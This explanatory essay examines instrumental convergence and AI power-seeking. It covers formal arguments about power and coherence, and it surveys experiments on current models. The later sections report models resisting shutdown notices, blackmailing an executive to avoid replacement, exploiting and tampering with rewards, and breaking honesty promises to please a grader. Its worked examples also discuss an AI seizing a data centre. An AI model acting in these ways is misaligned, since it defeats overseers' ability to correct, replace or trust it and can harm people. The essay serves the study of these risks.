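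Swapping outcomes lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but the guarantees are weaker because the agent may prefer the outcomes that the less powerful position leads to. In one of Tarsney's cases, the extra power doesn't make the agent any more likely to choose the more powerful position. Going up gives the agent chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down lets it choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If outcomes 1 and 2 are swapped in the upper path's lottery, going down offers that lottery plus one more, so it is the more powerful position. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down, so the two choices are equally likely.

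Some items on Bostrom's list fit these definitions fairly well. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and had it survived, it could have got roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney also counts improvements to an agent's own mind as gaining information if they help it learn more from evidence it already has. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser.

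Gallow objected that if power means the ability to pursue your ends with no downside, it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles with no downside. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when gaining power has a downside. If a position is better whatever the agent wants, the agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. But he concedes that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so one position will rarely offer every lottery over outcomes that another offers.

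### Why no ranking of power covers every choice

These definitions leave many positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

With four possible outcomes, his proof compares these two positions:

- **Remove one outcome.** The agent chooses an outcome to rule out, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3.
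- **Boost one outcome.** The agent chooses an outcome to receive a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Removing the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting a good one gives it 5/6, because the bad outcome still has a 1/6 chance. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it 1/3, while boosting the good one gives it 1/2. The two agents therefore make opposite choices.

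Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all random agents to be easy to please, or nearly all to be hard to please. Any complete measure must rank one of the two positions higher or rank them equally, and each option gives a wrong prediction for at least one of those populations. Whether the power to prevent the worst outcome matters more than the power to secure the best one depends on the agent's desires.

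### Why near-absolute power is tempting

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better than this for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever it wants. Near-absolute power is almost as good, because slightly reducing the agent's control changes its expected utility only slightly.

Suppose near-absolute power would let the agent give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97%, leaving 1% for each of the others. This power would be worth 0.97 to the agent that is hard to please. Its position that lets it boost an outcome is worth 0.5, so even if failure were worth nothing, it would give up that position for any attempt at near-absolute power with more than about a 52% chance of success. Near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to the agent that is easy to please. That agent has nothing to gain if it can already remove the bad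 outcome, but if it can only boost a good one, it would need about an 84% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile.

Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most maximisers unless their prospects were already very good or seeking power had very serious drawbacks. This conclusion matters most if a superintelligence has a good chance of getting such power. In a world with many strong competitors, trying to gain power could be dangerous and could rule out other things the agent wants. Tarsney compares this loss of options to powerful people giving up the chance of a quiet private life.

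Even absolute power in his sense need not take anything from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza. People would probably not defer in this way to a system that wanted their energy supply, so it would gain power at least partly at their expense.

### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

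Much of the apparent conflict depends on what counts as the same outcome. When arguing about survival, Tarsney treats being switched off as having roughly the same outcome as staying on but doing nothing. In Gallow's grand worlds, these outcomes differ, and an agent could strongly prefer either.

Grand worlds remove most of the guarantees in the table above. Different acts never lead to the same world, so the lotteries available after one act can't include those available after another. The set of lotteries available after an act also can't have room to spare in every direction, because none of them gives any probability to worlds that begin with a different act. One position can still contain a copy of another once worlds are swapped, but Tarsney's general result for that comparison is only weak convergence.

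Tarsney accepts that nothing would be absolutely convergent for agents with preferences about their own acts, since an agent might strongly dislike seeking power. He suspects there would still be a weaker tendency to seek power, because if we know nothing about an agent's desires, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it.

Tarsney and Gallow also make different assumptions about self-improvement. Tarsney assumes the agent is certain that its desires will stay the same and that it will keep maximising, so becoming cleverer can only help it. Gallow allows that an enhanced agent's choices may be hard to foresee. Tarsney's assumption fits an upgrade to faster chips fairly well. Gallow's doubt seems more appropriate for a new round of training, which could change the system's desires.

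The two philosophers set different standards for what would be worrying. Gallow is testing Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, which a bias slightly above even odds can't establish. Tarsney points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". Gallow's even odds are a good reason to doubt claims of near-certainty, but they are not reassuring. They come from desires drawn at random, so they don't estimate the real danger.

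Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that predictions of dangerous power-seeking need substantial assumptions about the agent. He suggests that these should cover how developers build the system, how well it can learn, and what environment they train it in. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis, but his result about incomplete rankings also supports this view.

### An unknown goal and an unfinished one

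An observer may be unable to say what an agent wants either because its desires are unknown or because it has no definite desires. Learning more about the agent would help only in the first case. Gallow and Tarsney study that case. Their agents have a definite score for every outcome, and only the observer doesn't know it. An underspecified instruction such as "improve yourself" is more like the second case, because it leaves most of the goal undefined.

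The random-desire models can still help a developer who expects training to fill in the missing words, because the developer is then uncertain about which definite goal the system will have. But if the gaps remain, the system may have no preference between some outcomes, and neither set of proofs covers that case. Treating a vague goal as a random one would wrongly attribute precise desires to the system.

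Knowing that the goal concerns self-improvement also breaks the symmetry that both sets of proofs rely on, as it did for Turner and colleagues' relabelled rewards.

This extra knowledge could make a dangerous act seem either more or less likely. If an agent's desires are random in Gallow's sense, it is as likely to raid a data centre as to leave it alone. Suppose a developer considers five readings of "improve yourself", from passing a fixed test to gaining unlimited capability, and thinks that only unlimited capability would favour the raid. The chance of a raid is then 20% if the readings are equally likely, but 70% if training rewards open-ended gains so strongly that unlimited capability has a 70% chance of becoming the goal.

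Whether a system would gain by seeking control also depends on how easy it is to please. A system that only has to pass a test, and already has a 99% chance of passing, would be worse off trading that for a 97% chance of getting whatever it wanted. A system that seeks unlimited capability may be much harder to satisfy. Suppose its score is proportional to its capability, the greatest capability it could reach scores 1, and people will allow it a thousandth of that. It would then give up a position worth 0.001 for a chance at control worth 0.97, even if that chance were only 0.2% and failure left it with nothing.

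But "unlimited capability" doesn't specify that the score is proportional to capability. If every tenfold gain counts equally, and the greatest capability within reach is a trillion times today's, then a thousandth of that maximum is a billion times today's and scores 9/12, or 0.75. The same attempt would then need more than a 77% chance of success.

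## Whether a superintelligence must be a maximiser

Gallow and Tarsney both assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Premise 2 rests on the similar assumption that the system told to improve itself chooses its acts by how well they serve its goal. People pursue their goals intermittently, and they often want incompatible things. The usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to be more consistent is that inconsistency can leave an agent worse off.

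### The money pump

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, describes a tenant who is choosing between three apartments at the same rent.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

The tenant prefers B to A because B is bigger and has a lovely view. She prefers C to B because C is bigger still and closer to work. She prefers A to C because A is even closer to work and has a better view. Each preference is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

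A rental agency can make money from a customer who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She chooses B over A, then swaps B for C at no charge. The agency then offers to move her from C to A for $25, and she pays. She has now paid $25 for the option she could have had at the start, and the agency can repeat the cycle, which would cost her $1,000 over forty rounds.

Philosophers call this a money pump, though the agent could lose anything it values, not just money. A self-improving system with circular preferences among a fast design, an accurate one and a versatile one could waste computing time rebuilding itself over and over.

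These are known as coherence arguments. The general idea, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, is that if you depart from expected utility theory, you must be following a "dominated strategy", meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't accept such losses for long, so it should come to act like an expected-utility maximiser.

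The apartment case proves much less than that. It gives the tenant a reason to avoid circular preferences, but she could rank the apartments in a fixed order and still not maximise expected utility. The theory also requires that she can compare any two options, and that her choice between two gambles doesn't depend on the parts they have in common. Many sensible people break this last rule, as the economist Maurice Allais showed with two choices:

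- $1 million for certain, or an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million

People often take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No way of scoring the prizes fits both answers, because if *u* is the score, the first answer implies that 0.11 × *u*($1m) is more than 0.10 × *u*($5m) + 0.01 × *u*($0), and the second implies that it is less. Decision theorists have a separate argument that people with this pattern can lose out when they face their choices in stages, but it is more contested than the argument about circles.

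### Why the loss matters

Thoma asks what makes losing the $25 irrational if the only standard is the tenant's own preferences between complete outcomes. The tenant prefers A to A minus $25, but she also prefers B to A and C to B. Wherever she stops, she could have had something she prefers, so by that standard stopping at A minus $25 is no worse than stopping at any of the others.

The tenant's loss looks foolish because we assume she has a more basic desire for money. Thoma thinks it is better to judge her choices by how well they serve that desire. But she can keep her money without giving up her circular preferences. She can foresee the last offer and refuse it, even though she would rather live in A, or she can temporarily change her preferences. Thoma concludes that the standard requirements of decision theory bind only agents who want their choices to be stable over time and across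 situations.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a puzzle, which Thoma also discusses, about a man wearing a device with 1,000 settings that gives him electric shocks. He gets $10,000 each time he goes up a setting, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He always prefers to go up one more, but at the top he is in agony and would give back nearly $10 million to return to the start. A self-improving system could make the same mistake with 1,000 upgrades that each add speed and reduce reliability by an undetectable amount. It could avoid this by working out a consistent score for every combination of speed and reliability. It could also decide in advance to stop after 200 upgrades and stick to that, which doesn't require it to be a maximiser.

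Most systems told to improve themselves would still get some benefit from making stable choices. A program that rewrites itself over many years will make little progress if each version undoes the last one's work. A system that only has to pass a test next week needs stability much less.

Thornley objects that the theorems leave out agents that can't compare all their options, such as the ones he proposes for solving the shutdown problem. For example, a system might have no preference between a fast design and an accurate one, but prefer a fast design with extra memory to a plain fast one. It might then swap the fast design with extra memory for the accurate one, and swap that for the plain fast one, losing the memory for nothing. It can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up, and still have no preference between fast and accurate.

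Bales also examines the argument from exploitation and concludes that it fails as it stands. One reason is that an agent with circular preferences loses money only if someone exploits them. Suppose a thorough search for such preferences would use $500 worth of computing, and the system estimates a 10% chance that somebody will ever take $25 from it. The search would save it $2.50 on average, so it would do better to leave its preferences alone. It would have more reason to search in a world full of other superintelligences looking for preferences to exploit.

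### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah makes a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some score, and this would hold even if every coherence theorem worked. A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if the exact history in which it twitches as it does scores 1 and every other history scores 0. The tenant also passes the test if she likes moving house and considers $25 a fair price for it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

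*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's reasoning as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. According to the comment, this argument is technically sound but misses a connection between coherence and having goals.

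Simplicity is a good candidate for that connection. The robot's utility function is a record of its twitches, so it is as long as the behaviour it describes and can't be used to predict anything new. "Win at chess" is only three words long, but it can be used to predict good moves in positions nobody has seen. Premise 2 requires a system that maximises something fairly simple. The post *Against Instrumental Convergence* grants that maximisers of simple utility functions would naturally seek survival and resources, but denies that most possible minds are like that.

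Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people have concluded too much from Shah's objection. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) points out that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can describe it that way. Coherence depends on the agent's preferences as well as its movements. A robot that twitches when it would rather stand still is behaving incoherently, even if an observer can describe the twitching as coherent.

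Coherence arguments can affect a system in two main ways. They are not, as Grace puts it, "going to fly in from the platonic realm" and correct irrational creatures, but the system may notice that its inconsistent preferences cause losses and reform itself, or its designers may pick systems that lose less. Both create a pressure towards maximising, which might be strong or weak.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) also has doubts about the pressure towards maximising. Nobody has measured how fast it would change a given system, or how close to a maximiser a system must be before it is dangerous. A system can also fail when it tries to make its preferences consistent. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. These preferences are circular. If the system tries to fix them by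 valuing oranges and pears equally, they remain circular, because it still prefers apples to bananas, now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and still prefers pears to apples.

### What else it could be

No physical system can maximise expected utility, because the calculation is far too large. Grace calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they push towards a goal without taking every good opportunity to advance it. These systems vary in how many opportunities they take. An ordinary thermostat takes very few. A cleverer one might open and close the windows, and one at the far end of the range might buy research, influence your culture and build a mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. Humans are somewhere in between, and Grace thinks we are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

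A list of possible plans shows what a few of these structures would mean for a system told to improve itself. For simplicity, every plan on the list is certain to work.

| Plan | Capability afterwards | Time needed | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune its own code | 1.05 times today's | 1 day | Yes |
| Rent more chips | 1.6 times today's | 1 month | Yes |
| Seize a data centre | 5.5 times today's | 1 year | No |

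A maximiser of long-run capability seizes the data centre.

A satisficer takes the first plan it finds that is good enough. If its standard is 1.5 times today's capability, it will either rent chips or seize the data centre, depending on which plan it thinks of first. It will probably think of renting first, but seizing the data centre would also meet the standard, and so might building a successor that maximises. A satisficer with a very high standard also behaves much like a maximiser, and competition would push developers to raise the standard. If one company's system grows 1.6-fold every year and a rival's grows 5.5-fold, after three years the first will be about four times as capable as it was and the second 166 times.

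An agent with a short horizon cares only about results that arrive soon. If its horizon is a week, it tunes its code, because the other two plans take too long. Grace notes that even a true utility maximiser might not want to control everything if it cared only about the near future. A short horizon offers less protection if the seizure can be broken into small thefts that each pay off the same day, since the system would have a reason to commit each one. There will also be demand for systems that plan further ahead, because developing a drug or running a company takes years. People could do the long-range planning themselves and assign the system a week's work at a time, but that is slower, and a competitor might let its system do the planning instead.

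A third kind of agent has firm limits on what it may do. It rules out the seizure before it compares plans, and then rents the chips. A firm limit holds however much the agent would gain, whereas a large enough gain could outweigh a fixed penalty for theft. Firm limits are hard to apply when the agent can't be certain whether an act would break them. If it refuses any act that has the slightest chance of involving stolen property, it can't rent chips. If it accepts a 0.1% chance each time, and the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will have broken the limit at least once after 1,000 acts.

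Self-modification could remove the limit. A ban on seizing data centres doesn't forbid the agent from writing a successor without the ban. Similarly, the indifferent agent described by Soares and colleagues had no reason to give its creations a working shutdown button. The limit therefore has to cover what the agent builds as well as what it does. If it does, the agent has no permitted way to remove it, and greater intelligence alone wouldn't provide one.

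Economic pressure may favour AI systems with firm limits. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who try to advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are hard to use without harmful surprises, customers should want less agentic systems. But customers have less reason to care about harm to strangers than about harm to themselves, so Grace expects the market to favour more agency than would be best for society.

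The last possibility is a system that answers questions without pursuing goals. If someone asked it how to improve itself, it would compare the three plans and stop there. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever its body is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably without ever searching for a new way to do it, and nothing would push it to become more coherent unless one of its reflexes happened to.

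The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to find this sort of possibility reassuring. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls that his main argument in a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. He now calls his arguments from that time "layer-1", meaning that they come to mind first and already have well-known answers. MIRI's answer is that a system can be goal-oriented without wanting anything, as the chess engine Stockfish is.

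That doesn't make every answering system like Stockfish, but it may not take much to turn one into the other. Somebody has to read each answer, decide what to do and do it, and Grace thinks goal-directed systems are economically appealing because they automate this work. A few lines of code can carry out a system's answers and prompt it for the next step. The combined system may then pursue a goal even though the part that answers questions does not.

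### Could it question its own goal?

All these structures leave the goal unchanged. In a 2021 paper, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a real superintelligence might reconsider its goal. They said the standard argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. To be beyond human control, a system needs general intelligence, which covers everything that people can do with their minds, including ethics. But the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They suggested that a system with general intelligence could work out that its goal was bad.

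Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence that wants to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose it will think that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't suppose it will think that killing all humans is bad, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon found it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and not the second.

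Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University, defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that the Go player could consider any thought that a human can, but says that considering a claim is different from accepting it. Intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means that it would cause suffering or break the Ten Commandments, the system can agree that it would be bad and still kill everyone.

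Häggström also thinks that a system would rarely change its final goal after reflecting on it, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. He gives an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser makes protecting ecosystems its goal instead. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

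*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent must protect its goal in this way. Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

He accepts that the reply would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that discovering it would make the agent follow it. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they were, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains.

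Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, in which a system's goal might drift as it reflects and eventually settle on one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers couldn't then give it just any goal, but they could try to start it near a good one.

Müller and Cannon's suggestion fits "improve yourself" better than it fits Go. A system can pursue the definite goal of winning at Go without asking what winning is. But a system that interprets "improve yourself" as "become better" in a moral sense has to think about which goals are worth having. If training has already turned the instruction into a goal of unlimited capability, though, Häggström's reply applies to the system as it does to the Go player.

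### Is the danger in the plans?

Some people on MIRI's side think that disputes about what kind of agent a superintelligence would be mostly don't matter. Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote *The Problem* for MIRI, argued in 2023 that the danger comes from the task. His example is a plan drawn at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve something extraordinarily difficult, such as running a human mind on a computer. He thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because most plans powerful enough to succeed are dangerous, whoever or whatever thought of them.

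This isn't quite instrumental convergence, which compares many different goals. Bensinger compares many plans for the same goal.

Drawing a plan at random is only one way a system could choose. If 1,000 plans would succeed and 990 of them would kill everyone, a random draw is 99% likely to be fatal. But if the system first checks each plan, and the check rejects 99% of the fatal ones and none of the safe ones, about ten of each remain, and a random draw from those is roughly 50% likely to be fatal. If the check catches 99.99% of the fatal plans, the chance falls to about 1%. The proportion of fatal plans matters a good deal because it determines how accurate the check has to be, but we can't infer from it whether the system checks its plans or cares about the result.

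The world also determines how much choosing a safe plan lowers the chance of success. If the best plan of all has a 90% chance of success and the best safe one has 70%, the difference is 20 percentage points. Whether a system accepts the lower chance depends on the system. An agent with firm limits will accept it, while a maximiser that doesn't care about people will choose the plan with the 90% chance.

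Bensinger's defenders answer with an analogy from physics. If you close a door between two equal containers of gas, you will almost never trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. In principle you could do it with a device that tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments. Perhaps nearly all the ways companies might build a superintelligence are like closing the door without the device.

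A superintelligence might choose a plan that disempowers humanity, but counting the possible plans can't show that it would. Today's systems learn to plan largely from human writing, and most plans that people write down leave everybody alive, so these systems don't start out choosing plans at anything close to random. Training that rewards only success could gradually remove this tendency toward harmless plans. The difficulty of the task also matters, because a system that has to reach a fixed test score has many harmless plans to choose from, while one that seeks the greatest possible capability probably has very few.

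### Doing without the maximiser

Arepo wants to abandon the idea of instrumental convergence in favour of a more empirical framework. In Arepo's view, the idea depends on the assumption that an AI must optimise to achieve its goals reliably, and on the claim that what is optimal for an arbitrary agent seldom leaves humans in control. Arepo compares it to other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, few of which turned out well, and suspects that its definition can't be repaired. Another worry is that belief in instrumental convergence may do harm, for instance by justifying warlike and nationalistic sentiment. Arepo claims no expertise, but has recently spent some 200 to 300 hours on technical AI safety.

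Arepo goes too far in calling the concept incoherent, since Tarsney's definitions are clear enough to prove theorems with, and the theorems don't contradict one another. Defenders can also argue that general intelligence would be impossible if nothing were useful for many goals, because a mind would have to learn everything afresh for each new task. This shows only that some skills and resources are widely useful, which few critics deny. Arepo's stronger objection is that the concept is a poor model of how AI systems behave, since neither the theorems nor the defenders' argument describes how a trained system chooses.

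Falling short of being a maximiser doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that training could leave models with a tendency to seek power for no further goal. They might also be excellent at hacking, where success is easy to check, but poor at judging whether a particular hack helps with a larger plan. Such a model might skilfully carry out dangerous steps in a takeover that had no plausible chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the threat from rational power-seeking. A competent maximiser with a 5% chance of taking control and a good permitted alternative would leave the data centre alone, at least for now, but a system that couldn't judge its chances might attack it anyway.

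## How current models act on loosely stated goals

Researchers can't test how a superintelligence would act on a vague instruction, but they can test current language models. Since 2025 they have put models in situations where finishing a job conflicts with accepting shutdown or replacement, or with being honest. These experiments give some idea of what influences how today's models act. They are a weaker guide to a far more capable system, partly because the models often suspect they are being tested.

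### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known shutdown test comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Thorstad describes a version in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

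The models may have valued staying on, or nobody may have told them clearly what to do when the two demands conflicted. Researchers at Google DeepMind soon argued for the second explanation, according to BlueDot, a training organisation that hosted a one-week project to replicate Palisade's setup.

The DeepMind team built its own version of the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down, so it could not comply and also finish the job. The team then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

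| Instructions to the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model to make way for a newer one | 100% |
| No stated priority, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

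OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

The 7% figure overstates Gemini's resistance, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, and Gemini often just tried to save its work or hand in its answers early. In the second version, though, a few of the failures were attempts to interfere with the shutdown itself. In a third of its failures in the first version, and 89% of them in the second, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle. The researchers compared this to an escape room. A player who has just spotted the key to the next door, and hears a voice announce that taking it will end the game early, will probably assume the voice is part of the game.

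Besides stating the priority, the third version told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from better directions about how to comply. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that they did not completely stop the resistance. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in its own setup, that wording worked less well than the team's own.

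### A survival drive or a job to finish

These results count against the idea that the models valued survival for its own sake. If they had, they should have resisted harder when they faced being wiped, and at least a little after the maths was done.

But they don't count against instrumental reasoning. The robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay on only until it has delivered the coffee, so an agent that accepts shutdown once its task is over is behaving as we would expect from the argument. One of the Palisade researchers later agreed with a member of the DeepMind team that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task.

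The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring the fix is. Some readers of the DeepMind analysis thought it showed only that today's models prioritize explicit instructions over finishing the task. They argued that a sentence about shutdown closes off one harmful shortcut, and developers can't list all the others in advance. Others thought a general rule might work, such as forbidding the model to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they fully understood it. But when one reader predicted that telling the models to "obey the intent of the user" would not stop the resistance in this test, the main defender of the general rule agreed, because the situation is so odd that the user's intent is unclear.

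These results are fairly encouraging about one kind of vagueness in the instruction "improve yourself". When the prompt made two demands without ranking them, the models tended to favour the task, but one clear sentence reversed that. A developer could add a similar sentence about the off switch. However, the models in these tests took their goal from the prompt, and a model that does that can take its limits from the prompt too. The DeepMind researchers expected more resistance if the goal had come from training instead.

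A model that never resists in 1,000 runs could also still resist on rare occasions. If a model resisted once in 400 runs on average, a test of that length would miss it about 8% of the time, and a system that faced the same choice a million times would resist about 2,500 times. Thorstad points out that nothing in Palisade's test would have caused significant harm, and he thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that keeps working on a maths quiz might behave differently if continuing meant hurting somebody.

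### Blackmail to avoid replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment tested models from several companies in scenarios where they could harm someone. In one, the model worked for a fictional firm and learned that the firm was about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. In a harsher fictional scenario, some models let a person die.

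In some versions, the model had a goal that clashed with the firm's plans, so being replaced would have set that goal back. In the more revealing version, the model had no explicit goal and read that its replacement would have the same aims but perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

The standard argument doesn't predict that a model would resist being replaced by a successor with the same aims, since the successor would carry on the work. A model might doubt that the aims were the same, and one wrote that this claim "cannot be verified". But others, without raising that doubt, made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical" or invented an ethical rule that permitted them to protect themselves. Some hardly considered the replacement and reasoned that, since they had served the firm well, removing them must be bad for it. Anthropic could not say how much of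 the behaviour came from a desire to survive, how much from poor reasoning and how much from suspicion of the setup.

Explicit warnings did not reliably stop the harmful behaviour, whereas DeepMind's clarified instructions worked every time. However, DeepMind's instructions specified which of two demands took priority and gave the model a simple way to comply. A general warning against causing harm leaves open whether the model's own removal would be the greater harm.

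Critics called the scenarios contrived, with some justice. The model discovers a threat to itself and a scandal it could use against the person behind the threat, like a character in a thriller, and a system trained on human writing has learned how such stories usually continue. This weakens the study as evidence about motives. But a system that will commit blackmail when its situation resembles a thriller is still dangerous if it ever meets such a situation. The blackmail rates come from a handful of invented stories, so they cannot be used to forecast behaviour in ordinary use, and the models in the study are now several generations old.

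### Learning to exploit a loophole

In both sets of tests, the researchers placed an obstacle in front of a finished model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, instead describes what models picked up during reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Its researchers designed four games, each with a flaw. In one, the score only stood in for what the designers wanted, and in another the model could tamper with the reward. Nobody told the models to look for flaws, but they often learned to exploit them.

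Control over its own score helps a model with any task that has a score, so it is a natural candidate for a convergent instrumental goal. But the games were designed to have loopholes, so the fact that models find them doesn't show whether models would seek power in a setting without loopholes.

These games and the shutdown and blackmail studies show models taking particular shortcuts to particular goals, which is a necessary but small part of the instrumental convergence thesis. A direct test, which none of them ran, would give otherwise identical models many unrelated goals and check whether they all used the same means.

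### Models that aim at the grader

A model can also do the right thing in training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models aim to do what their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, rewards rather than what their developers want. The paper calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because the two aims lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

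The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, set in a world where the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models respond, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding job that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

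They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

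The 87% was close to the late version's usual rate before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader wanted honesty, although according to the same documents the company's leaders did not. The late version could therefore keep a promise, but did so mainly when it expected the grader to approve.

The same pattern appeared on questions with no moral stakes. Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach copies that the grader and another party disagreed about trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Training made much less difference when the documents described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, a version trained in how to cheat on tests shifted towards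 the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The instruction "improve yourself" doesn't define improvement, so a reward-seeking system would guess how it will be scored and use that as the measure. If the scoring is good and continuous, the system might look obedient. But apparent obedience is no reason to expect good behaviour where nobody is scoring the system, or where it could take over the scoring.

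Højmark and colleagues' measure counts a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to avoid modification and pursue some other goal later. The study therefore leaves open which motive the models had, which is the point that matters most for instrumental convergence. The measure also applies only to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and to versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model gets.

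In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was a project for a short course, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, but the result is a good reason not to assume that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

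### What varied training might favour

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues across four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

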